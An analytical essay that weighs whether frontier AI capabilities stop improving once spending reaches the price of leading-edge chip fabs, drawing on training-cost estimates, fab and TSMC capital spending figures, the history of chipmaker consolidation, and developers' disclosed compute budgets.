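# Whether frontier AI capabilities plateau when spending reaches the cost of semiconductor fabs

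## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their most capable AI systems by running very large computations on specialised chips. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cost of the hardware and energy for one finished model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on how long frontier developers can keep improving their models by spending more.

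The claim is that AI capabilities will not plateau until spending on chips and data reaches the scale of semiconductor manufacturing, meaning tens of billions of dollars. This implies that only organisations able to pay that much can stay at the frontier. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay for investors by tmychow, makes a similar argument. It compares AI developers with chipmakers, whose rising factory costs drove most competitors out of the leading position.

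### What the money buys

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set those values in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts large amounts of text (or other data) piece by piece, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the order in which skills appear. A network guessing at random needs 8 bits of information per character. One that has learned letter frequencies needs about 5, and one whose sentences have started to make sense needs perhaps 2. People need around 0.7. The later improvements are numerically tiny, but Gwern argues that they require common sense and reasoning, so a small fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability.

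Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts it according to how well it did. RL is part of post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes post-training as a growing focus of capability improvements. The same chips also have to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference, so a bigger computing budget does not necessarily mean a bigger pretraining run.

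Training consists largely of multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think*. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the economics of compute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on roughly 24,000 chips.

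Data spending covers collecting, cleaning and curating text and code, work that *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* (2024) counts among the main burdens of training a language model. It also covers synthetic data, which is training material that models generate, and the tasks and expert answers that RL needs. The cost of data centres counts as compute spending because they house chips. Cottier and colleagues divide the cost of developing a few well-known models into hardware (47–67%), research staff (29–49%) and energy (2–6%), with no separate category for data.

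A fab (fabrication plant) is a factory that makes chips. A leading-edge fab, which uses the most advanced manufacturing process in production, costs more than $10 billion, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025).

### Three propositions in one sentence

The claim combines a proposition about returns, one about a threshold and one about access. They can fail separately.

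The returns proposition is that capabilities keep rising as spending rises. Its best-known earlier version is Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that more sophisticated behaviour emerges when developers train ever larger networks of a suitable design. A correlation between spending and capabilities does not establish the proposition, because methods improve as budgets grow. tmychow estimates that effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) rose a hundredfold between GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4.5, and that algorithmic progress contributed a factor of ten. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but that it had no marked advantage over smaller models such as GPT-5. One company's model is weak evidence about returns to scale, since its rivals may have had better algorithms. A fair test therefore has to hold methods constant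 or allow for them.

The threshold proposition is that this rise lasts at least until spending reaches the cost of a chip factory. There are two rationales for this threshold. The first is precedent, since private chipmakers have repeatedly financed enormous assets to gain a technical lead. The second is physical. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* sets out which constraint a developer meets at each level of investment in compute. At around $30 billion, the developer needs a fab to be significantly upgraded, and at around $300 billion, it needs a new cutting-edge fab built from scratch, which takes four to five years. Both rationales concern the financing and supply of compute, so neither gives a reason for a neural network to stop improving at that price.

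"The scale of semiconductor manufacturing" could mean the price of one fab, a chipmaker's yearly investment, or only the factory cost behind the chips that AI uses. On the last reading, AI spending passed that scale some time ago. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, earned $200 billion in revenue on about $6 billion of depreciated factory investment at its manufacturer, TSMC. The more natural reading is the price of one or a few leading-edge fabs, which fits the claim's own figure of tens of billions of dollars.

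The access proposition is that spending at this scale determines who can train frontier models. Cottier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion at a much lower price, expecting billion-dollar training runs by 2027 to exclude all but the best-funded organisations. High costs exclude competitors for long only if further spending keeps improving capabilities. If capabilities stagnated, tmychow argues, freely available models would turn the leading developers' product into a commodity. Competitors could catch up because the frontier would no longer be advancing.

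### Floor and ceiling

"No plateau until tens of billions" can be read in two ways. On the floor reading, capabilities do not plateau while spending is below that level, and they may or may not plateau above it. On the ceiling reading, they plateau when spending reaches that level. In ordinary English it is easy to slide from the first reading to the second, just as someone told that a shop will not open until nine expects to find it open at nine.

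Let C(S) be the best capability that spending S can buy, and let S* be the threshold. The floor reading requires C to keep rising for every S below S*. The ceiling reading requires C to go flat, or nearly flat, from S* onwards. Suppose capability stops rising at S* in one case and at a hundred times S* in another. The results for every model that costs less than S* would be the same in both cases. A long run of successes below the threshold therefore supports the floor reading but not the ceiling reading. If anything, a smooth trend right up to S* makes a sudden stop there less likely.

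GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, and Gwern noted that its scaling had not reached a regime "where gains effectively halt". That was evidence that any plateau lay above that cost. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from the same year, cited a scaling analysis that implied the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though the post suggested this might be a misunderstanding. Only a model trained with more compute than that could settle the matter. GPT-4 later used more than twenty times that amount, and Fortune (2024) described it as a better reasoner than its predecessor.

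### Two ways to stall

Capabilities might plateau because extra spending no longer improves them, or because spending stops growing when nobody can or will pay for the next step. *Are we in an AI overhang?* listed limits on investment and a breakdown of scaling laws as separate constraints in 2020, when both were a long way off.

On a chart of capability by year, a plateau caused by exhausted returns looks much like one caused by exhausted funding. On a chart of capability against spending, the curve flattens if returns are exhausted but is still rising at its last point if the money ran out first. Cheaper chips or a government willing to pay would restart progress that had stopped for lack of money, but would do little if the method had stopped working.

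*Slowdown After 2028* examines what happens if funding stops growing. The computing power of frontier training systems has grown by a factor of about 3.55 a year because hardware has become cheaper and budgets have grown. If budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only as fast as price-performance (computing per dollar) improves, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Physical supply can also limit growth, even when funding is available. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examines four such limits: power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large computations.

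Funding also depends on returns. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, told Fortune that for a developer to spend 1% of GDP on one training run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Investors who see small gains may stop funding larger runs well before the gains reach zero. If progress then stalled at the price of a fab, the lack of funding could be mistaken for a technical limit of neural networks.

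### Four measures of spending

Whether AI spending has reached the threshold depends on which spending one counts.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The computation that produces one released model | Earlier experiments and failed runs |
| Training cluster | The cost of building the connected chips on which a run takes place | The developer's other computing |
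| Annual compute spending | One developer's yearly bill for research, training and serving users | Most staff and data costs |
| Sector capex | The yearly capital expenditure of all companies building AI data centres | Running costs such as electricity |

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and factories. Cottier and colleagues calculate the amortised cost of the final training run, which covers only the share of the hardware's life that the run uses up, and then add the cost of energy. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average.

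Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* argues against counting only the cost of the training run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and a developer needs the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models anyway. Counting the cluster instead raises the cost of GPT-4 from the commonly cited $100 million to about $500 million.

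An example with newer hardware shows how much the measures differ. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which come in racks of 72, needs about 1,390 racks. *Slowdown After 2028* puts a rack at about $4 million with everything included, so the cluster costs about $5.6 billion. If the chips last four years and the final training run takes three months, one-sixteenth of that life, the run's share is about $350 million, before energy and staff. With the post's assumptions about chip speed and a 40% utilisation rate, the run uses roughly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about forty times GPT-4's training compute. A cluster of this size is realistic, since Anthropic's Project Rainier has about the same computing power in Amazon's chips, according to *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025).

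If a fab costs $10–20 billion, the training run costs 2–4% as much and the cluster between a quarter and a half as much. Annual compute spending has already reached the price of a fab. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Capital expenditure across the sector is approaching $1 trillion a year, roughly 50 to 100 times the price of a fab.

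The cluster is the closest match to a fab, since a company pays for either one up front and then uses it for years. Annual spending is a better measure of what a developer can afford to sustain. Sector capex is the least comparable, because much of it doesn't go toward frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

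### Plateau and slowdown

Capabilities plateau if they stop rising, or nearly stop, while spending continues, and slow down if they keep rising at a lower rate than before. The two are easy to confuse because even successful scaling has diminishing returns. In the usual scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute, each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous compute. A comment under *Slowdown After 2028* describes progress that "continues its logarithmic slog at an exponential expense rather than genuinely plateauing".

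Suppose, as a simplification, that capability rises by a fixed amount b for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the yearly gain is b × log₁₀(g). That gain is 0.55b when compute grows 3.55 times a year and 0.15b when it grows 1.4 times a year. Frozen budgets would therefore slow annual progress from this source to about a quarter of its former rate, but not stop it. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" if compute growth slows, because constant spending still adds chips to the stock, the chips improve, and research continues.

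Showing a plateau would take several successive models, preferably from more than one developer, rather than one disappointing release. Each model would need to have several times the compute of the last without being clearly better on tests that still leave room to improve. Scores that flatten near 100% show only that the test has become too easy. Gwern's description also allows a more practical kind of plateau, where gains remain possible but would require far more scale than is feasible.

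Any effect of a funding limit on capabilities would be delayed, because developers need time to learn to use larger clusters and algorithms keep improving for a while after compute growth slows. According to a guess in another comment under *Slowdown After 2028*, if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. Good results in the year when spending crosses the threshold are therefore weak evidence against a stall caused by funding.

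## What semiconductor manufacturing costs

Fabs make chips by building up layers of microscopic switches, called transistors, on silicon discs called wafers. Every two or three years chipmakers introduce a new manufacturing process, or node, that fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, began volume production of its N5, N3 and N2 nodes in 2020, 2022 and 2025, and A16 and A14 are due to follow. Node names once referred to nanometres but are now only labels.

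### From one machine to a whole industry

The most expensive tool in a fab is the lithography machine, which projects the pattern of a circuit onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the price of the newest type, known as high-NA, at more than $400 million. *台积电法说会*, 张's news account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that TSMC will wait until 2030 to adopt high-NA machines, when it expects the technology to be mature and affordable enough for volume production.

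ICLE puts the cost of a whole fab in the United States at $10–20 billion or more. Recent proposals are slightly above that range, at about $22 billion per fab. In November 2026 TSMC applied for tax relief on a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, Texas. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that tools and equipment account for $14 billion of it. The application covers a single fab, according to *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (黃, 2026), and TSMC has yet to make a final investment decision. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) describes other Texas documents in which an unnamed manufacturer proposes spending $45 billion on two fabs. TSMC's original budget for Phoenix was similar per fab, at $65 billion for three.

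Fabs differ in size, so the cost of a given capacity is a better basis for comparing nodes. Bajarin (2026), an analyst, estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. One reason he gives is that new transistor designs make much of the older equipment obsolete, whereas chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of it at the last major transition. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, has not confirmed these amounts, but said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the same monthly output needs substantially more capital at N2 than at N3, and will need more again at A14.

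A full process generation also includes years of research and several fabs. In the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on capex and $30 billion on research and development, and both N3 and N2 reached volume production. That suggests around $100 billion per generation. The figure is rough because the total includes packaging and older processes, and because TSMC is still adding N2 capacity.

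TSMC's capex was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. For 2026 it first budgeted $52–56 billion, then raised the range to $60–64 billion in July, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It kept that range in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, as Focus Taiwan reported, and $15.7 billion in the second. 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高* (2026) puts third-quarter spending at $13.8 billion. The nine-month total of $40.6 billion almost equals the 2025 total, but TSMC would need to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its range. For 2027, analysts expect about $75 billion on average, and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

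Bajarin projects that the industry will spend $125–145 billion on wafer-fab equipment in 2026 and notes that some estimates exceed $170 billion. These figures exclude buildings. Equipment makes up 62% of the budget for TSMC's Texas fab, and if that share held everywhere, the industry's total capital spending would be about $200–235 billion. The true figure may be lower, because a company that upgrades an existing fab spends little on the building.

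| Item | Cost | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| One high-NA EUV machine | Over $400 million | 2025, ICLE |
| One leading-edge fab | About $22 billion | 2026, Texas proposals |
| Capacity for 50,000 N2 wafers a month | $28–30 billion | 2026, estimate by Bajarin |
| TSMC's capex in one year | $40.9 billion, then $60–64 billion | 2025 actual, 2026 budget |
| One process generation at TSMC | Roughly $100 billion | 2021–2025, calculated from company totals |
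| All chipmakers' equipment purchases in one year | $125–145 billion | 2026, projection by Bajarin |

"Tens of billions of dollars" therefore covers anything from the cost of one fab to a year of TSMC's capex. It is too low for the semiconductor industry as a whole. The AI sector's capex, at nearly $1 trillion a year, is already four or five times the semiconductor industry total estimated above.

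### Rock's law

Fabs have become more expensive throughout the industry's history. According to Conversable Economist, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited Arthur Rock, an Intel board member, with the rule that the cost of building a fab doubles every four years. Under this rule, a fab that costs C₀ today would cost C₀ × 2^(t/4) after t years, which is growth of about 19% a year.

In a rough test against ICLE's history of prices, Rock's law describes the period from 1968 to 2002 well. A leading fab cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and a few billion by the early 2000s. If $4 million in 1968 and $2 billion in 2002 are representative, the price rose 500-fold in 34 years, or 20% a year.

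The law fits the years since then badly. It predicts that a fab price of $2 billion in 2002 would grow to $128 billion in 2026, nearly six times what TSMC plans to spend in Brazos County. The actual increase is about 11% a year, or a doubling roughly every seven years. Comparing the Texas project with Intel's Fab 32 in Arizona, which opened in 2007 and cost $3 billion, gives almost the same rate. Bajarin's figures for equal capacity at N5 and N2 also give a similar rate, 11–12% a year.

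The starting values are guesses at what "a few million" and "low billions" mean, but other reasonable choices give growth of 18–24% a year for the first period and 9–12% for the second. Without general inflation, the rates would be roughly 14% and 7%, so growth still slowed.

A threshold set at the price of a fab therefore rises, but slowly compared with AI spending. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending that starts at a tenth of the price of a fab would reach that price in 2.6 years if the price stayed fixed, and in 3.0 years if it rose by 11% a year.

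### Fixed costs and the foundry model

Most of the cost of a fab is fixed, so its owner pays it however many wafers the fab produces. The average cost of a wafer is F/Q + v, where F is the fixed cost, Q is the number of wafers produced over the fab's accounting life, and v is the cost of materials, labour and power for each wafer.

Suppose a fab that can process 50,000 N2 wafers a month costs $29 billion, and its owner writes off the cost over five years. At full capacity, it makes 3 million wafers in that time, and each carries about $9,700 of fixed cost. If the owner can sell only half as many, each wafer carries about $19,300, and a rival with a full fab can charge a price at which the half-empty one loses money. This disadvantage grows as fabs become more expensive. At N5, with a fixed cost of $16 billion, the same drop in sales would have added about $5,300 to the cost of a wafer instead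 of $9,700.

Companies such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments originally designed their chips and made them in their own fabs. That worked when a fab cost millions of dollars, but few companies sell enough of their own chips to fill one that costs billions. A foundry fills its fabs by making chips that other companies design. TSMC, founded in 1987, was the first large company to do only this. A foundry's customers are busy at different times, so pooling their orders keeps its machines running, and it spreads the cost of developing each new process over all of them. ICLE describes this as turning the designer's fixed cost of owning a fab into a variable cost paid per wafer. Nvidia and Qualcomm grew to their present size without owning fabs.

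Pooling has also kept the burden on TSMC manageable. According to ICLE, its capex has been between 30% and 50% of revenue since 2009, except for a slightly higher peak in 2021. The share was 34% in 2025, and the record 2026 budget will be 34–36% of revenue if revenue grows by 44%, as TSMC forecasts. The company has been able to pay for its capex from its own operations, which generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash in 2025, when capex was NT$1.3 trillion.

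TSMC's sources of revenue are becoming less varied, however. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 58% of its revenue in 2025 to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 29% to 21%. A sharp fall in AI spending would now leave more of TSMC's capacity idle than it would have a few years ago. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July that customer concentration did not worry him. He also said that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

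### From more than twenty companies to three

Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make logic chips (the kind that compute, as opposed to memory) at the leading node. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would leave foundries to develop new digital processes. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009, creating GlobalFoundries. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip plants. GlobalFoundries abandoned its own 7-nanometre process in 2018, and UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, stopped pursuing the leading edge at about the same time. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain there. China's SMIC is still trying to catch up, but export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines.

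Money explains much of this, but not how the surviving firms rank. ICLE attributes TSMC's lead to its early investment in EUV and to Intel's difficulties with its 10-nanometre process. Intel did not fall behind for lack of funds. Even in 2024 it spent $16.5 billion on research and development, though this covered chip design as well as manufacturing, while TSMC spent $6.4 billion. Wei similarly told analysts that government support and a lot of money are welcome, but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more, and that there is "no shortcut". As head of the market leader, he has an interest in discouraging newcomers, but Intel's experience supports his view.

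ICLE also argues that each new node restarts the competition, so companies that have fallen behind can overtake the leader. This has been true of the companies still competing at the leading edge, but none of those that left has returned as a manufacturer.

Most companies that stopped manufacturing at the frontier stayed in business. Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries and UMC still sell chips made on older processes, and AMD designs some of the world's most advanced processors and has TSMC make them. The rising cost of fabs determined who could manufacture at the frontier, but any designer with enough orders could still buy wafers made there. Whether AI developers will consolidate in the same way depends partly on whether the owners of the best models sell access as freely as foundries sell wafers.

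### Terafab

SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since early 2026, plans to make its own chips. It and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, plan to build a chip complex called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) describes a plant with over 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and at least 3,000 employees. The total investment could eventually reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*. That is almost twice TSMC's capex budget for 2026.

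SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework for Terafab, with specific projects, timelines and spending commitments still subject to negotiation, according to a SpaceX securities filing cited in the Epoch Times story *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). Intel joined in April 2026 and is expected to contribute expertise in design, manufacturing and packaging.

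In October, TSMC publicly acknowledged its talks with Terafab (Chen, 2026, *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*). The two sides seem to disagree about who would run any resulting fab. Musk said his companies would build and operate the complex and TSMC might sublease part of it. TSMC's Wei said any fab resulting from the talks "has to be run by TSMC".

Terafab's first phase would cost less than TSMC's single proposed fab in Brazos County. TSMC, with decades of experience, does not expect that fab to start production until 2031, and a newcomer is unlikely to be faster. Terafab is therefore evidence that the owner of an AI developer is willing to spend the price of a fab, but nobody will know for years whether the money has bought the ability to make leading-edge chips.

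### Did chip progress stop at some price?

Chips kept improving while the price of a fab rose from a few million dollars to more than $20 billion. A 2002 prediction that chips would not plateau before a fab cost $10 billion would have been correct, but progress did not end at that price. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028 and of two successors, A13 and A12, in 2029. This history is a precedent for the floor reading of the claim about AI and counts against the ceiling reading, though only by analogy, since neural networks and transistors improve for different reasons.

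The improvements have become smaller, though. Compared with N2, A14 will offer 10–15% more speed at the same power, or 25–30% lower power at the same speed, and nearly 20% more density. At 20% a step, density doubles after about four steps. N2 entered volume production in late 2025 and A14 is due in 2028, so a doubling would take roughly a decade, compared with the two years in Moore's prediction. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and reach high-volume production.

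Chipmakers have partly made up for this by using more silicon. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a single chip, but advanced packaging joins several chips so that they work almost as one. According to 张, TSMC already produces packages five times that maximum area and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. The number of transistors in a product can therefore keep rising quickly even when density doesn't. But customers pay for the extra silicon, so the price per transistor matters more than it used to.

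For most of the industry's history, the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell with every node. Bajarin argues that it levelled off years ago and is now rising. In his model, manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost around $11 at A16, within a range from the high single digits to the low teens. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin estimated wafer prices, transistor density and yield (the share of chips that work) from incomplete data. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

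TSMC's statements make the slope plausible. The cost of a working transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. A14's density is just under 20% higher than N2's, so if yield is unchanged, its transistors will be cheaper only if its wafers cost less than about 20% more. Huang has said that A14 will need more capital per wafer, but not how much more. ICLE, by contrast, still describes each generation as promising more performance at a lower cost per transistor. That was broadly true for the industry's first fifty years, but it is doubtful for large AI chips at the newest nodes. Even for those chips, computing per dollar can keep improving for a while, because better designs get more useful arithmetic out of each transistor.

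Chipmaking has slowed but not plateaued, as those terms are defined for AI. Fewer companies make the advances, and the advances are smaller and no longer guarantee cheaper transistors. Bajarin thinks costs like these would once have forced a pause, or at least a drastic slowdown, but haven't this time because AI companies earn enough from each chip to pay the higher price. If he is right, further progress in chipmaking depends on AI developers continuing to increase their spending.

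## What frontier developers spend on compute and data

Anthropic's preparations to go public have made AI spending easier to check. The company published a prospectus in October 2026 and amended it three times in November, adding third-quarter accounts. The evidence for other developers is thinner, consisting of court testimony, leaked accounts, press reports and outsiders' cost models based on chip prices and power use.

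### Final training runs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. They priced the final training runs of 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, starting from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. This hardware loses value mainly because newer chips do more per dollar, and they put the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%.

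Suppose the hardware cost A to buy, and its chips had been on the market for t years when training began. Its value at that point was

V = A / e^(0.32t)

and a run lasting d years used up part of that value, at a cost of approximately

0.32 × V × d + energy.

The 0.32 is the same depreciation rate, written for continuous decay. If a company pays $800 million for hardware and starts a three-month run when the chips are two years old, V is about $420 million and the run uses up about $34 million of it. Electricity adds a little more. The total is close to the paper's result for GPT-4, which is $40 million for a run on $800 million of hardware.

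The most expensive training run of 2017, for Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, cost about $600,000. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although it used more compute. Google avoids paying another designer's markup by having its own chips made, and the estimate also assumes that those chips had lost more than half their value before training began. These individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of three to five. The growth rate is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and is 2.6 if the runs are priced at cloud rental rates.

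On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of hardware and energy, and the rest of the server made up 29%. Including experiments and failed attempts, compute for a whole project cost between 1.2 and 4 times as much as the final run. Staff cost almost as much as hardware at that time, but that has changed. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel and $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Staff therefore made up only 15% of the two combined, although these figures cover the whole company and not only model development.

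Only scattered estimates exist for newer models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. That covers 246 million hours on H100s, an earlier generation of Nvidia chip, at about $2 per chip-hour. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, using data from Epoch AI, shows the cost of the most expensive known training run rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and July 2026.

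Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed a more recent run in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He put the pretraining of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, at under 200 megawatts for about two months. The industry often measures computing capacity by the power it draws, and Patel gives the usual cost as $10–15 million a year for each megawatt. The run then cost at most

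200 MW × 2/12 of a year × $10–15 million = $330–500 million.

Running 200 megawatts for two months takes about 290 gigawatt-hours of electricity, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 310 for Grok 4. The two estimates are for different companies and were reached in different ways, so their agreement is a rough check on the size of a recent frontier run. Both are also near the older trend, which would raise the cost from $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 to about $550 million in 2026.

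The Mythos figure does not include RL. Patel said RL used less power than pretraining at any one time, but he did not say how long it lasted. If it had run at the full 200 megawatts for another two months, the total would be at most $1 billion. OpenAI and Google may have made larger runs whose costs are not public. Even a run ten times as expensive as the upper estimate for Mythos would cost $5 billion, less than a quarter of the price of a fab.

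### The clusters behind the runs

Patel cites $40–50 billion as the usual price of servers and networking for one gigawatt, excluding the building and power plant. At that price, the equipment for 200 megawatts costs $8–10 billion, a little under half the price of a $22 billion fab. This is the best available figure for the cluster behind a known frontier run.

A cluster of about 500 megawatts would cost as much as a fab, and developers are building single sites well above that size. According to Epoch AI, xAI aims to expand its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, spread over many sites and drawing 1.9 gigawatts. There is no public evidence that anyone has used a whole site of that size for one final training run.

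Technical difficulties may explain this. Patel said that Anthropic had multiple gigawatts when it trained Mythos but could not easily apply them all to a single model. Engineers have to keep the chips synchronized, which is harder when the chips are in different places. In RL, generating more attempts at each task does not necessarily improve the result. If Patel is right, the size of a developer's largest training run depends on how well the developer can coordinate chips as well as how many it can afford.

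### Annual compute spending

The figure of about $16 billion for OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 comes from press reports, but other evidence supports it. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chip stock from its disclosed power capacity and found it broadly consistent with $16 billion at plausible rental prices. OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts are also compatible with the figure. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, they show costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. The $50 billion for 2026 is a plan, so actual spending may differ.

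Anthropic started much lower. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), it spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Adding the third quarter to the first-half total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

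| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No comparable figure | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | $5.8 billion | Roughly $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | About $16 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion planned | $18.8 billion by the end of September |

The 2024 figure for Anthropic is based on reports that its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. The 2025 figure is the sum of $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving users, which Epoch AI derived from press reports of Anthropic's finances. If Anthropic spent only as much in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year would be about $29 billion, just over four times the 2025 total.

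Part of the increase reflects higher prices. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Patel puts the price of SpaceX's short-term capacity at $25–40 million per megawatt, two to three times the usual rate. If all of Anthropic's short-term compute had cost twice the long-term price, its total compute for the quarter would have cost about $7.4 billion under long-term contracts instead of $9.9 billion. Spending can therefore rise faster than the amount of compute it buys, and comparing it with the price of a fab will overstate the compute of a developer that pays more to get capacity quickly.

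Future commitments are much larger than current spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages about $105 billion a year from October 2026, or the price of nearly five fabs.

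Anthropic's largest contracts include about $121 billion for Google's cloud and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's chips through 2029. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also describes five-year leases worth $125.2 billion for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic.

Such totals do not show what a company will eventually pay. Either side could cancel the SpaceX agreement of May 2026 with 90 days' notice, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Data centres can also open late. OpenAI's corresponding figure is a forecast, not a total of contracts. In August 2026, the company expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion.

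Google and Meta do not separate frontier AI from the rest of their computing. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning capacity served cloud customers, and part of the rest ran products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used slightly less than half. It is unclear whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, although Google owned several times as much. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. It has since put more emphasis on frontier AI.

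### Why final runs are a small part of the bill

Even at $500 million, pretraining Mythos cost less than 6% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to research. Patel estimates that a leading developer has devoted about 50% of its compute to research, 10% to developing the models it releases and 40% to inference.

Research here means testing ideas before committing to a large run. Staff try new network designs, data mixtures and training settings, usually at smaller scale, and many of the ideas fail. A mistake in the final run would waste months on the company's best hardware, so developers have good reason to spend heavily on these experiments. The results also improve later models, which makes it hard to say how much of the research spending to attribute to any one release.

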